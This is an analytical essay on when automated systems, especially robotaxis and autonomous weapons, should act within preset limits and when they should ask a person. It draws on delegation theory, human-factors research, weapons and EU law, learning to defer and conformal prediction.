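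Kaplow also argued that when people can easily find out what a rule requires, they are more likely to follow it than a standard whose content is decided only after they act. Something similar is probably true of people who share the road with robotaxis. A driver at a dark crossing can anticipate a car that always takes its turn, but cannot know when a remote worker will answer.

Comparing a crude rule with a careful judgement unfairly favours the judgement. Kaplow avoided this by separating how detailed a law is from when its content is decided. A rule can contain dozens of exceptions, and a court can apply a standard crudely. For a robotaxi, the fair comparison is between a remote worker with half a minute to look and the most detailed rule the company could build. Driving software that has learned from millions of miles works much like a very detailed rule, so it can cope with more variety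 than any list of instructions an engineer could write by hand.

The legal analogy is limited because a court applies a standard after the event, while a remote worker has to answer before it. *Rules and Standards When Compliance Costs Are Private Information* models a situation closer to the remote worker's, in which a regulator waits until the people it regulates have taken their first steps, infers their compliance costs from those steps, and then sets the requirement. The regulator decides with better information, but anyone who guessed wrong has to adjust, so waiting is more attractive when adjusting is easy. A robotaxi can easily follow a remote worker's advice to change route before it turns into a blocked street. Once it is in the street with other cars behind it, following the same advice may require it to reverse.

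Institutions often combine the two approaches by approving rules instead of individual actions, and *Toward a Science of Intent* (2026) proposes the same for AI agents. Its "delegation envelope" is the set of actions that an agent may take without asking. The agent must ask at the edge of the envelope and escalate or abstain outside it. When the agent can only estimate whether an action is within its authority, the paper sets the required probability according to the action's severity, and a more severe action never requires a lower probability than a less severe one.

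### The case for leaving the machine free

Varied conditions may call for a separate decision in each case, but a person need not make it, because the machine can also decide case by case. Economists study this problem in delegation theory, which concerns how much freedom a principal should give an agent who knows more about the situation but wants something slightly different. Bengt Holmström introduced the model in 1977, and *Optimal delegation* (Alonso and Matouschek, 2008) described the best limits on the agent under more general assumptions.

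In the simplest version, the right action is a number, called the state, which is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and s. The agent sees the state, but the principal does not. The agent prefers an action b above the state, and the principal's loss is the square of the gap between the action and the state. If the agent chooses freely, the loss is always b². If the principal fixes one action in advance, the best choice is the midpoint, s/2, and the expected loss is s²/12.

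The principal can usually do better with a cap, a boundary that leaves the agent free below it. The cap changes the agent's choice only when the state is high, and the best cap equals the average state in those cases. *Benefiting from Bias* (Ball and Gao, 2023) gives this condition for a wider class of problems. A cap at k takes effect when the state lies between k − b and s, where the average state is (k − b + s)/2. Setting this equal to k gives k = s − b. The expected loss is then b² − 4b³/(3s), as long as b is at most s/2. At b = s/2 the loss is s²/12, and the principal gains nothing from giving the agent any freedom.

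Suppose the state is the best speed for passing some roadworks, anywhere from 0 to 12 metres per second, and the car's software prefers to drive 2 metres per second too fast. The best speed cap is 10, with an expected loss of about 3.1, while the best fixed speed is 6, with an expected loss of 12. If the state could be anything up to 24, the loss from the best fixed speed would quadruple to 48, while the loss with the best cap would rise only to about 3.6. The loss with the best cap can never exceed 4, the square of the software's bias. Greater uncertainty about the state therefore makes the agent's freedom more valuable, if the agent can observe the state and its aims are close to the principal's.

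This conclusion does not require every state to be equally likely. Alonso and Matouschek (2008) show that the best limits are still a range of permitted actions when the agent's preferences are sufficiently aligned. In *Relational Delegation* (2007), they studied a principal who deals with a series of agents and found that a threshold is best for almost all distributions of the state if the bias is small.

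A principal who insists on the final say may do worse than one who delegates. *Authority and Communication in Organizations* (Dessein, 2002) compares delegation with an arrangement in which the agent only reports and the principal decides. The principal does better by delegating unless the conflict of aims is large relative to the uncertainty, and keeping a veto typically lowers the principal's expected result unless the conflict is extreme. An agent with different aims has a reason to distort its reports, so the principal decides with poorer information than the agent has. However, *Informational control and organizational design* shows that the ranking of the two arrangements reverses if the principal can restrict how precise the agent's information is.

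Robotaxi software does not normally distort its reports to influence a remote worker, so Dessein's result is only weak evidence against giving the worker a veto. But video over a mobile network still gives the worker less detail than the car's sensors measure. Suppose the worker judges the right speed past the roadworks without bias, but with a typical error of 3 metres per second. The expected loss is then 9, compared with about 3.1 if the car chooses its own speed below the cap. If the worker's typical error is only 1 metre per second, the expected loss is 1, and asking is worthwhile if labour and delay add less than 2.1 to the loss. The worker might be that accurate if the fire brigade had told the company about a hose across the road around the corner, where the car's sensors cannot detect it.

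A worker's accuracy also depends on effort. In Ball and Gao's model, the agent must exert effort to learn the state, and an agent with little control over the decision gains little from learning it. A remote worker whose advice the car can reject may have similarly little reason to look carefully, although good training could make up for this.

*A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (2025) applies the trade-off between accuracy and aims to AI. It argues that a person can rationally hand a particular type of problem to a moderately misaligned system if the system judges more accurately or can do things the person cannot.

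This case for freedom depends on b staying small, and it may not. Software that has learned to balance speed and caution on ordinary roadworks may balance them badly in a street full of fleeing people. Suppose its preferred speed there is 6 metres per second too high, while the cap is still 10 and the best speed still lies between 0 and 12. The expected loss is then about 18, compared with 12 for a fixed speed. Even without better information about the street, a person could help by recognising that the software's usual priorities no longer fit.

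Theorists reach different conclusions about agents whose aims the principal does not know, largely because they start from different assumptions. Alonso, Gan and Hu (2026), in *Robust Delegation*, judge each set of limits by its worst case. They find that not knowing the agent's aims can justify giving it more freedom, even to take actions that would never be best for the principal. *Friend or Foe* (2025) considers an AI that wants either to help or to hurt its designer, and studies how to bound the risk by limiting its information and discretion. The second model is probably too pessimistic for a robotaxi, whose software is not hostile. The operator still has to keep the software's mistakes tolerable in a new city, where nobody knows how large b is.

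The theory also supports combining preset boundaries with run-time decisions. In *Commitment vs. Flexibility with Costly Verification* (Halac and Yared, 2016), the principal can pay for an audit that verifies the agent's information. If the audit is cheap enough, the best arrangement is a threshold with an escape clause, where the agent acts freely up to the threshold and can request an audit to go beyond it. A robotaxi that may drive at up to 10 metres per second past roadworks, and must ask a person before going faster, roughly follows this design.

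### Which work needs human judgement?

Researchers who study operators often start by considering what kind of thinking a task requires. Cummings (2014), in *Man versus Machine or Man + Machine?*, argued that computers are relatively strongest at routine skills and people at work that requires expertise under high uncertainty. She added expertise as a fourth category to the Danish engineer Jens Rasmussen's classification of behaviour as skill-based, rule-based or knowledge-based.

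Skill-based work is a practised response to an error signal, such as keeping an aircraft at the right altitude. Rule-based work follows a procedure, as when a pilot consults the manual after a warning light comes on, and much of the difficulty is recognising which procedure applies. Knowledge-based work requires a mental model of the situation. In 2009, for example, the captain of a US Airways flight whose engines had failed had to decide whether he could reach an airport, and chose to land on the Hudson River. Expertise, in Cummings's sense, comes from using such knowledge under very different conditions, so a pilot who has dealt with many failures is more of an expert than one who has flown the same number of hours without any.

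Cummings considered skill-based tasks the best candidates for automation if the sensors are reliable, and rule-based tasks possible candidates if the rules are well established and tested. For knowledge-based tasks, she wanted computers to organise and filter information. For tasks that call for expertise, she judged human reasoning superior but thought automation could assist. She reasoned that an algorithm can take into account only the variables its designers identified and quantified. For example, a route planner with no information about a crash may send a car into the queue behind the crash. She ranked the tasks the same way when discussing unmanned aircraft in the National Academies' *Man vs. Machine or Man Machine?* (2018).

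Cummings argues mainly for collaboration between people and automation. In the Hudson landing, for example, the captain chose the river while the aircraft's software trimmed the plane and calculated the ideal glide speed. She also cites an experiment in which one operator controlled several robots in a search task. Results were up to 50 percent better when the operator could coach the automation than when it worked alone. That figure is the most favourable result, and the experiment dates from 2012 or earlier, so it is weak evidence of what coaching would add to a current system.

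Another of Cummings's examples shows that people can also fail under uncertainty. In 2009, ice in the speed sensors of Air France Flight 447 gave the pilots false readings, and the aircraft crashed. She attributes the crash to pilots who lacked the knowledge or expertise to cope. In the earlier calculation, the ice raised h along with e. Her ranking therefore supports asking an expert, not just whoever is on duty.

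Advances in AI have made some of what Cummings wrote about computers out of date. She described computer vision as lagging far behind human sight, and thought it would be extremely difficult for a driverless car to follow a traffic officer's gestures. She also wrote that knowledge-based reasoning was beyond computers, but only "for now". Robotaxis now drive through city traffic with nobody at the wheel, and in 2019 Waymo published a video of one of its cars following a police officer's hand signals at a junction where the traffic lights were out. One video does not show how reliably the car can do this, but the task is no longer a good example of something that only people can do.

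Her ranking may still describe the order in which tasks become easy to automate, but it does not settle which tasks should be left to people. As software improves, e may drop below h in cases that engineers once referred to a person, and asking a person would then make the decisions worse. Better software weakens the argument about missing variables less, because a more capable model still cannot use a fact that nobody has given it, such as a police plan to clear the street in ten minutes.

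More capable software can also make it harder to tell when people should step in, because its answers may look certain when the situation is not. Cambridge Judge Business School's *Why human expertise still matters in the age of AI certainty* (2026) reports research by Virginia Leavell on experts who present AI results to others. Experts who strategically adjusted the output preserved their authority, while those who amplified it too much risked creating an illusion of certainty. This finding is about the experts' authority and does not show that their adjustments made decisions more accurate.

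### Features that favour each method

The features in the table often occur together, with some favoring a human decision and others a preset boundary. For example, a burst water main may be a rare event, but a car that waits for a human decision may block the street, so the operator still has to estimate the consequences of each option.

| Feature of the environment | Method it favours | Reason |
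|---|---|---|
| Similar cases recur often | Preset boundary | Many cases share the cost of writing and testing it |
| Cases are rare and varied | Human decision at run time | A rule would seldom apply and would often fit badly |
| Harm follows within a second or two | Preset boundary | No answer can arrive in time |
| The system can wait safely and cheaply | Human decision at run time | The cost of waiting, w, is low |
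| Stopping is cheap and an error would be catastrophic | Preset boundary that stops the system | Even a small human error rate costs more than stopping |
| A person can learn facts that the sensors miss | Human decision at run time | The person's error rate can be well below the machine's |
| Conditions vary, but the system measures them well and its aims have held up in them | Wide preset boundary | The system can adapt to each case without the cost of asking |
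| Conditions are new and the system's aims may no longer fit | Human decision at run time, with a tight boundary until someone answers | A person may recognise that the usual priorities are wrong |

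## Which decisions do law and ethics reserve for a person?

Some laws and ethical arguments reserve a decision for a person even when a machine would make fewer mistakes, so comparing error rates and costs is not always enough to determine who should decide. For example, judges decide on bail and parole, although some evidence suggests that algorithms predict reoffending at least as well as experts do. *On Meaningful Human Control in High-Stakes Machine-Human Partnerships* (McCoy, Burkell and colleagues, 2019) still argues for human control over such decisions because of their moral dimension.

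### Reasons that do not depend on accuracy

People are answerable for a decision if those it affects can demand reasons from them and are owed a reply. A cyclist injured by a robotaxi can demand an explanation from the company but cannot sensibly demand one from the car. Answerability therefore requires a person, though that person need not be involved at the moment of decision. Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, argue that whoever sets an AI agent's limits must answer for what it then does, even if they are not at fault, because they had a chance to take precautions beforehand. By the same reasoning, a manager who approved a robotaxi's rule for dark crossings is answerable for a crash at one, whether or not anyone was watching the car.

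Arguments from dignity are more demanding. The Holy See, among others, holds that no machine, however advanced, should ever control whether a human being lives or dies. The usual explanation is that a machine can identify someone as a target but cannot understand what killing a person means. If so, somebody has to consider the particular person before the weapon fires, so limits set in advance are not enough.

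Ordinary weapons also fail this test. An artillery crew that shells a building 20 kilometres away does not consider each person inside. A defender of the argument can reply that the crew at least chose this building at this time. But a commander who sends an autonomous weapon against one building for the next ten minutes has made much the same choice, so the reply leaves little difference between a run-time decision and a narrow preset boundary.

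The right to be heard lets people state their case to someone who can still change the outcome. If a bank refuses a woman a loan because it has confused her with someone of the same name, she needs a way to point this out. Software could correct that mistake, and it can now also read a letter explaining that an applicant missed payments while caring for a dying parent. The right to be heard is therefore a strong reason to keep the decision open to change, but a weaker reason to require a human listener, unless the applicant is also entitled to an answer from someone who takes responsibility for it.

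None of these reasons makes a strong case for having a person decide what a car does at an ordinary dark crossing. The company can answer for the car's rules, and the car is not judging anyone. American policy has treated cars and weapons differently. Firlej and Taeihagh (2020) point out in *Regulating human control over autonomous systems* that federal transport guidance no longer assumed that a vehicle needs human control, while the Department of Defense had written human judgment into its weapons policy in 2012. The contrast is reasonable because weapons, unlike cars, harm people when they work as intended.

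### Meaningful human control

Campaigners and diplomats who debate autonomous weapons often call for "meaningful human control", but for years few could say what it required. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) proposed two necessary conditions, tracking and tracing.

A system satisfies the tracking condition if it responds to the relevant moral reasons of the relevant people and to the facts that bear on those reasons. If the reasons or the facts had been different, the system would have behaved differently in the appropriate way. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven illustrate a failure with software that learned to tell wolves from huskies by detecting snow in the background. It classified its pictures correctly, but it would have labeled a husky in the snow a wolf. A system can track the reasons of people other than its operator, as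 when a car tracks those of the legislators who wrote the traffic rules.

The tracing condition requires at least one person involved in designing or using the system to be able to understand what it can do and what effects it may have. The same person must also understand that others may rightly hold them responsible. A weapon fails this condition, and so is outside meaningful human control, if its programmers know its weaknesses but think its use is the commander's business, while the commander accepts responsibility but overestimates the weapon.

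Neither condition specifies when the person must act. The idea of tracing comes from cases such as the drunk driver, who may be unable to control the car when it crashes but is responsible because they chose to drink earlier. A preset boundary can also satisfy both conditions. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven suggest that a vehicle unable to deal safely with pedestrians and cyclists could remain under control if planners gave it a separate lane. Nobody decides individual cases there, but the reason for protecting pedestrians still shapes how the vehicle operates, and the planners know why the lane exists.

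A run-time intervention can also satisfy the conditions, for example when a remote worker sees a fire engine approaching a dark crossing and tells the car to wait. Either method can fail. If a school moves and nobody redraws the slow zone around it, the zone no longer tracks the reason for having it. If remote workers confirm crossings without knowing which obstacles the car tends to overlook, their presence does not help meet the tracing condition.

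Preset boundaries may serve broad aims better than intervention at run time. Baum and colleagues distinguish proximal reasons, such as the need to brake now, from distal ones, such as a driver's plan to get home safely rather than quickly. A car could brake and merge faultlessly but still go faster than that plan calls for. Someone checking each manoeuvre would probably find nothing to correct, whereas a lower speed limit set before the trip would address the problem directly.

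Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven acknowledge that two people can accept both conditions of the theory and still disagree about which reasons are relevant and how reliably a system must respond to them. Meaningful control also does not guarantee good conduct. On their account, a commander who knowingly uses an indiscriminate weapon for an unlawful attack has meaningful control over it, and is guilty for that reason.

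### The moral crumple zone

The easiest way for an institution to make someone responsible for a machine is to put a person next to it and require a signature. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes how the nearest human operator may then take the blame for a failure they had little control over, which protects the technology's reputation. The title refers to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside.

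One of her examples is the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. The software failed to recognise the woman as a pedestrian, and Uber's self-driving mode disabled the Volvo's own automatic braking. Within days, though, the local police chief suggested Uber was probably not at fault and that the safety driver might face charges. Prosecutors later declined to charge Uber, and the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023.

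Elish also shows how certification can produce this result. Under the American rules she describes, an autopilot counts as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over. If the pilot then fails to recover the aircraft, the autopilot has still met its standard, and the pilot is the only component that can be said to have malfunctioned. The Three Mile Island nuclear accident of 1979 followed a similar pattern. The operators shut off pumps that were cooling the reactor, and newspapers blamed human error, but the control room had no direct indicator of the water level, which the operators needed to know.

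Operators are sometimes at fault, however. American investigators concluded in 2019 that the Uber driver had been looking at her phone, and also criticised Uber for supervising its drivers poorly. Elish does not claim that every automated system has a moral crumple zone. When a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s, the press blamed the computer, partly because months of inquiries had already assigned the fault to the manufacturer. Her article is about public blame, mainly in the United States, and does not cover legal liability.

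Defenders of meaningful human control can accept nearly all of this. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven say that being present, or pressing a button when a light comes on, is not enough. Their tracing condition is meant to ensure that somebody is able and motivated to prevent harm, so a signature from someone who cannot prevent it does not meet the condition.

Another reply is to hold those further from the controls responsible. Baum and colleagues divide failures according to whether someone specified the limits badly, someone translated them badly into the system, the system did not comply, or nobody inspected the results properly. A different person or organisation would be responsible for each. The British Parliament's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 takes a related approach by protecting the person in the driving seat from prosecution for how an authorised car drives itself. Shielding operators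 from unfair blame works only if someone else becomes answerable, because otherwise an injured person has nobody to turn to.

### What the US weapons directive requires

Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and revised in 2023, is the main American policy on autonomous weapons. Its central sentence requires designers to make it possible for commanders and operators to apply "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive does not require a human to approve every strike, though many people read it that way.

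US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 requires that autonomous weapons allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of ..." This does not mean an operator must approve each target, because the directive regulates but does not ban autonomous weapons, which it defines as those that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. A commander can exercise judgment by deciding where, when and against what to send a weapon, and the word "appropriate" allows the level of judgment to vary with the weapon and the situation.

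According to Firlej and Taeihagh, the United States avoided the word "control" because it could suggest that a weapon needs constant human input. An American delegation told a United Nations expert group that an operator who reflexively approves whatever the weapon recommends has control over it but exercises little judgment. Elish's objection is similar, but the delegation used this point to defend automation.

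The directive relies heavily on preset boundaries. The 2023 text requires a weapon to complete its engagements within limits on time, area and other factors that match the intentions of its commander and operator. If it cannot, it must stop or get further input from the operator before continuing. Senior officials must approve most new autonomous weapons before development and again before use, but they approve the type of weapon rather than each shot. Some defensive systems that an operator supervises are exempt from that review. Patriot air-defence batteries are a familiar example of such supervision, since they can engage incoming missiles automatically unless the crew intervenes.

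This wording may soon change, or may already have changed. In June 2026 President Trump ordered an update to reflect advances in AI, according to the Associated Press article *Trump calls for military to accelerate use of AI while protecting Americans* (2026). *Trump Issues AI National Security Directive* (Edwards, 2026) gives a 90-day deadline, which ended in early September, and annual reviews after that.

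A separate document, a targeting doctrine that the military revised in April 2026, points towards less human approval at run time. According to Bloomberg News' *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, the doctrine's chapter on the future foresees a move from humans initiating actions to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". A person could then at best veto an action, and the system would not need approval before starting it. A Pentagon official replied that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. The two statements can both be true, since the official described present practice.

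Associated Press reports a dispute between the Pentagon and the AI company Anthropic that also shows the limits of the American policy. Anthropic wanted its contract to rule out fully autonomous weapons, but the defence secretary insisted on allowing any use the Pentagon considered lawful. Anthropic probably would not have needed such a clause if the directive had already prohibited these weapons.

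### The Red Cross and the UN talks

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven contrast two positions on whether human judgment during the planning of an attack is enough. Peter Asaro, a philosopher who campaigns against autonomous weapons, wants a human to decide on each attack shortly before it begins. Mark Roorda, a Dutch military lawyer, argues that commanders keep sufficient control if they follow NATO's targeting procedures properly when planning the attack.

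Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven agree with Roorda that control does not require someone close to the event, but they doubt that commanders can currently meet the tracing condition. Before using an autonomous weapon, a commander would have to judge, among other things, how it will behave around civilians, whether the enemy could tamper with its software, and whether staff could deactivate it in time. A commander may be unable to make these judgments even if an official procedure requires them.

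The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, proposed stricter boundaries in 2021. It wants states to prohibit autonomous weapons whose effects nobody can sufficiently predict, and the use of any autonomous weapon against people. For other autonomous weapons, it recommends limits on the kind of target and on the duration, area and scale of use, along with human supervision and the ability to intervene and deactivate the weapon in time.

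The ICRC's position depends on the target. It would accept a weapon that selects its own targets among incoming missiles, within narrow limits and while a person can veto its choices. Its proposed ban on autonomous weapons that target people would in effect require a human to choose the target, because a weapon that waits for that choice is not autonomous under the ICRC's definition.

Governments have discussed such rules in Geneva for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts specific weapons. Their expert group works by consensus, so a few states can block an agreement. Its mandate was to prepare elements of a possible agreement for the treaty's review conference in November 2026. Drafts from the group's chair used the phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control", which combines the American term, "judgement", with the one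 campaigners prefer, "control", and lets the required amount of each depend on the context. The group can only recommend text, so by early October 2026 the talks had produced no binding rule on autonomous weapons.

### European law on automated decisions

The European Union has binding rules on automated decisions, though not for weapons. Article 22 of its General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them, such as a refusal of credit. There are exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by legislation or made with the person's explicit consent. Where the exception rests on a contract or consent, the person still has a right to be heard, and can demand human intervention, state their view and contest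 the result.

Baum and Laux read the main rule as requiring a person's approval before a decision takes effect. They object that its wording concerns only whether a person took part, so an employee who approves everything might satisfy it. A bank clerk who has to sign 600 refusals in an hour has six seconds for each and can do little more than sign.

Regulators and courts have read the article less literally. European data protection authorities require the involvement of someone with the authority and competence to change the decision. In 2023 an appeal court in Amsterdam treated Uber's deactivation of drivers for suspected fraud as automated decisions, because the staff involved had little more than a symbolic role. The same year, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice decided that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender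 relies heavily on it, even when an employee of the lender makes the final decision.

Article 14 of the AI Act, a law from 2024, requires providers of AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk to design them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. These systems include those that assess job applicants or creditworthiness. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system safely. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough independent checking.

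Article 14 generally requires a working human veto, but not human approval of each output. Baum and Laux think a well-prepared overseer with a veto may protect people better than the token human approval that the wording of Article 22 permits. They are probably right when the overseer has time to act. However, Article 14 is meant to reduce risks across all the cases a system handles, while Article 22 gives a right to each individual, who may care little that the system performs well on average.

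Baum and colleagues write that setting limits in advance and revising them with experience is arguably a form of the oversight that Article 14 demands. The article's qualification "appropriate and proportionate" gives this reading some support. But the abilities the article lists include overriding an output and halting the system, so preset limits alone would be hard to defend where a person could have done either in time.

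Enforcement may be difficult. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, argue that the causes of automation bias do not match how the law divides duties between the company that provides a system and the organisation that uses it. It is also hard to prove that bias affected a decision when nobody can establish what the unbiased decision would have been.

Article 14 adds a requirement for remote biometric identification, which means recognising people at a distance, for example by comparing faces from a station's cameras with a list of wanted persons. The organisation using the system may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it. If each wrongly confirmed one false match in ten, and their errors were independent, both would confirm only one in a hundred. Two people looking at the same blurred picture will do worse,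 because their errors are not independent. Article 14 allows exceptions in the fields where such systems matter most, namely policing, migration, border control and asylum, if the rule is disproportionate under EU or national law.

The duties in Article 14 do not apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026, but an amendment postponed them. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists as high-risk, including biometric identification, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already fall under EU safety law.

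### Which texts require a run-time decision?

Only a few of these provisions require a person to decide each case, and they mostly concern decisions about identifiable individuals.

| Text | What a person must do | Are preset limits enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Directive 3000.09 (2023 version) | Exercise appropriate judgment, which can happen before the attack | Often, if the weapon stops or asks when it cannot stay within them |
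| ICRC proposal, force against people | Choose the target | No |
| ICRC proposal, other targets | Supervise, with time to intervene | No, although strict limits are also required |
| GDPR Article 22, main rule | Take a real part in each significant decision | No |
| GDPR Article 22, contract or consent | Reconsider the decision if the affected person asks | Yes, until someone asks |
| AI Act Article 14, general rule | Oversee the system, with the power to override and stop it | Probably not on their own |
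| AI Act Article 14, remote biometric identification | Confirm each match, by two people separately, before anyone acts on it | No, unless an exception applies |

These rules largely do not apply to robotaxis. The AI Act leaves most requirements for vehicles to separate EU legislation on vehicle approval, and a decision to cross a junction is not the kind of decision about a person that Article 22 of the GDPR covers. German law requires a technical supervisor who can approve certain manoeuvres, but the car handles ordinary traffic without approval. For most of a trip, the law therefore leaves the operator to decide which situations the car should refer to a person.

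## When should the system call a person, and what should it do while it waits?

A robotaxi should call a person when the chance that its own choice is wrong exceeds a threshold. The threshold follows from the costs of acting and asking, but the calculation now needs an estimate for the individual case instead of the car's average error rate. Let p be the software's estimate of the chance that it is wrong at this particular crossing. As before, asking is cheaper than acting when pL is greater than hL + c + w, and dividing both sides by L gives the threshold:

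p > h + (c + w)/L

With the earlier figures (a human error rate of 1 percent, $6 for labour and waiting, and a loss of $10,000 from a wrong decision), the threshold is 1 percent plus 0.06 percent, or 1.06 percent, and almost all of it comes from the person's error rate. If a wrong decision costs only $1,000, the $6 adds 0.6 percent instead, and the threshold rises to 1.6 percent.

A system that can tell easy cases from hard ones can ask for help much less often. Suppose nine crossings in ten carry a 0.5 percent chance of error and the tenth carries a 35.5 percent chance, which averages to the 4 percent used before. Asking only at the hard crossings costs about $56 per crossing on average, compared with $106 for asking at every one, and the remote workers receive a tenth as many questions.

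All this depends on p being roughly accurate. Software is calibrated if it is wrong in about 2 percent of the cases where it estimates a 2 percent chance of error, and likewise for its other estimates. If it estimates 1 percent when the true chance is 4 percent, the car acts at an expected cost of $400 when asking would have cost $106. If it estimates 2 percent when the true chance is 0.5 percent, the car asks at a cost of $106 when acting would have had an expected cost of $50. With these figures, overconfidence costs more than underconfidence.

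Calibrated software can still be useless for deciding when to call a person. *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration* (Nalisnick, Qian and colleagues, 2026) defines calibration relative to a way of grouping cases, and the coarsest grouping puts all cases in one group. If the car in the example estimated a 4 percent chance of error at every crossing, it would be right on average, but it could not identify the hard tenth of crossings and would ask for help at all of them.

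Calibration near 1 percent is also hard to check. In 1,000 crossings with a true error rate of 1 percent, chance alone can easily produce from 4 to 16 errors. A company would need tens of thousands of comparable cases to distinguish 1.0 percent from 1.1 percent.

### Fixed rules and learning to defer

A fixed rule, such as "ask for help at every dark traffic signal", avoids the estimate. Engineers can write it in an afternoon, and a regulator can check whether the car obeys it. But the car will ask for help even at empty crossings where it would rarely go wrong, and a power cut across a district will make every car there ask at once. The rule also does nothing in situations its authors left out.

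Calling a person whenever the software's confidence falls below a cut-off covers more situations, but someone has to choose the cut-off from past cases. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026) tests this approach on AI models that grade other models' answers and escalate the grades they have low confidence in. Increasing the number of past cases from 96 to 384 reduced the median share of escalated grades from 32 to 13 percent and the measured risk from 5.2 to 2.9 percent. With few past cases, a cautious operator has to set the cut-off so that the system calls a person more often than necessary.

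Neither method accounts for whether the person would do any better. Learning to defer does, because engineers train the software on examples that include the person's answers. One part of the software chooses an answer, and another, the rejector, estimates how likely the person is to be right in such a case. The software refers the case if the person is more likely to be right than its own best answer. This is the threshold above with labour and waiting costs set to zero and h estimated separately for each case. If neither the car nor the remote worker can see through fog, a confidence cut-off would refer the case, but a well-trained rejector would not.

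Nalisnick and colleagues prove that the rejector must be calibrated finely enough to locate the cases in which the person is better and those in which the system is better. This becomes harder as the person's expertise grows, and impossible when the person relies on information that the system cannot observe. Suppose the police tell a remote worker that a street is about to close. The worker can now judge much better than the car whether to enter the street, but nothing in the car's data marks it as one to ask about. The worker or the company therefore has to send the information to the car without waiting for a question.

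Standard learning to defer also treats the person's accuracy as fixed. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) cites a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms, who correctly cleared about 83 percent of the healthy cases early in the morning but only 72 percent late in the morning. Mou and colleagues therefore let the rejector use the time and the accuracy of the person's recent answers.

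They tested this on sorting small pictures, with simulated people whose accuracy followed the records of three real annotators. Their method raised the combined accuracy of person and software by 3.3, 2.2 and 0.9 percentage points over standard learning to defer. When they replayed 200 actual answers from each annotator, the gains were 3.8 points (95 percent interval 1.7 to 6.0), 1.8 points (0.5 to 3.3) and 0.8 points, though the smallest gain could have been chance. Two further tests, on chest X-rays and hate speech, used only simulated people, and in the X-ray test the researchers exaggerated the fatigue to make the methods easier to tell apart.

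Most of the improvement came from learning when in a session accuracy usually falls. Performance fell by at most 0.36 points when the software received no feedback about the person's answers, so an operator might get much of the benefit from a timetable. Feedback mattered more when the person departed from the usual pattern. The software gets this feedback only on cases it refers, so if it stops referring cases to a tired worker, it cannot detect that she has recovered after lunch. Mou and colleagues suggest referring an occasional case to check.

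### Conformal prediction

A system can use conformal prediction to decide when to ask a person, based on how many options remain plausible. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) applies the method to robots that take spoken or written instructions. In the paper's example, someone tells a robot to put "the bowl" in the microwave when a plastic bowl and a metal one are on the counter. If both remain plausible, the robot asks which one.

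A robotaxi company could use the method to decide when a car should ask which lane is open at roadworks:

1. The company collects past cases in which it knows the right answer, for example 99 sets of roadworks.
2. For each case, it calculates a score, which is 1 minus the confidence that the software gave to the right answer. A high score means that the software thought the right answer unlikely.
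3. It sorts the scores from low to high. If it will accept a miss rate of ε among N cases, it takes the score at position (N + 1)(1 − ε), rounded up. For a 5 percent miss rate this is the 95th score of the 99. Suppose that score is 0.7.
4. At new roadworks, the software keeps every option with a confidence of at least 1 − 0.7 = 0.3. If one option remains, the car acts on it. If several remain, it asks.

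If the car's confidence is 0.60 in the left lane and 0.35 in the right, both options remain and the car calls a person. If its confidence is 0.85 in the left lane and 0.10 in the right, only the left lane remains and the car takes it.

The method guarantees that the right answer will be among the remaining options in at least 95 percent of cases. This guarantee does not require calibrated confidence, but if the software's confidence is a poor guide, more options tend to remain and the car calls a person more often.

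The guarantee assumes that the past and new cases are exchangeable, which means roughly that they come from the same conditions and could have arrived in any order. It is an average over all cases, so the error rate could be higher on foggy days or when the car acts alone. Suppose that in 50 of 1,000 cases the right answer is missing from the car's remaining options, and that in 500 cases only one option remains. If all 50 misses are among those 500, the car is wrong in 10 percent of the decisions it makes itself, far above the 1.06 percent threshold. Ren and colleagues also assume that the person answers correctly. Under these assumptions, their robots needed 10 to 24 percent less help than robots using other methods.

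Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *From Debate to Decision*, tested the method on groups of three language models that debate exam questions for four rounds. After the final round, the groups had agreed on a wrong answer in 586 cases. With a 5 percent miss rate, conformal prediction left no option or more than one in 81.9 percent of these cases, which would have gone to a person. The other 106 or so wrong answers would have been accepted without review. Simple confidence cut-offs caught about as many wrong answers as conformal prediction did. The conformal method's advantages were its guarantee and the short list of candidates it gives the person, though no people took part in the test.

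Changed conditions can break the guarantee. *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift* (2026) examines eight supply-chain prediction tasks before and during the COVID-19 pandemic. The share of cases in which the right answer was among the options fell by less than 1 percent in some tasks and by more than 70 percent in others. In the worst-affected tasks, the software made wrong predictions with more confidence than before. Standard tests detected changed conditions in all eight tasks but barely indicated which ones would fail, so an operator could not have used an alarm for unusual conditions to decide where to send people.

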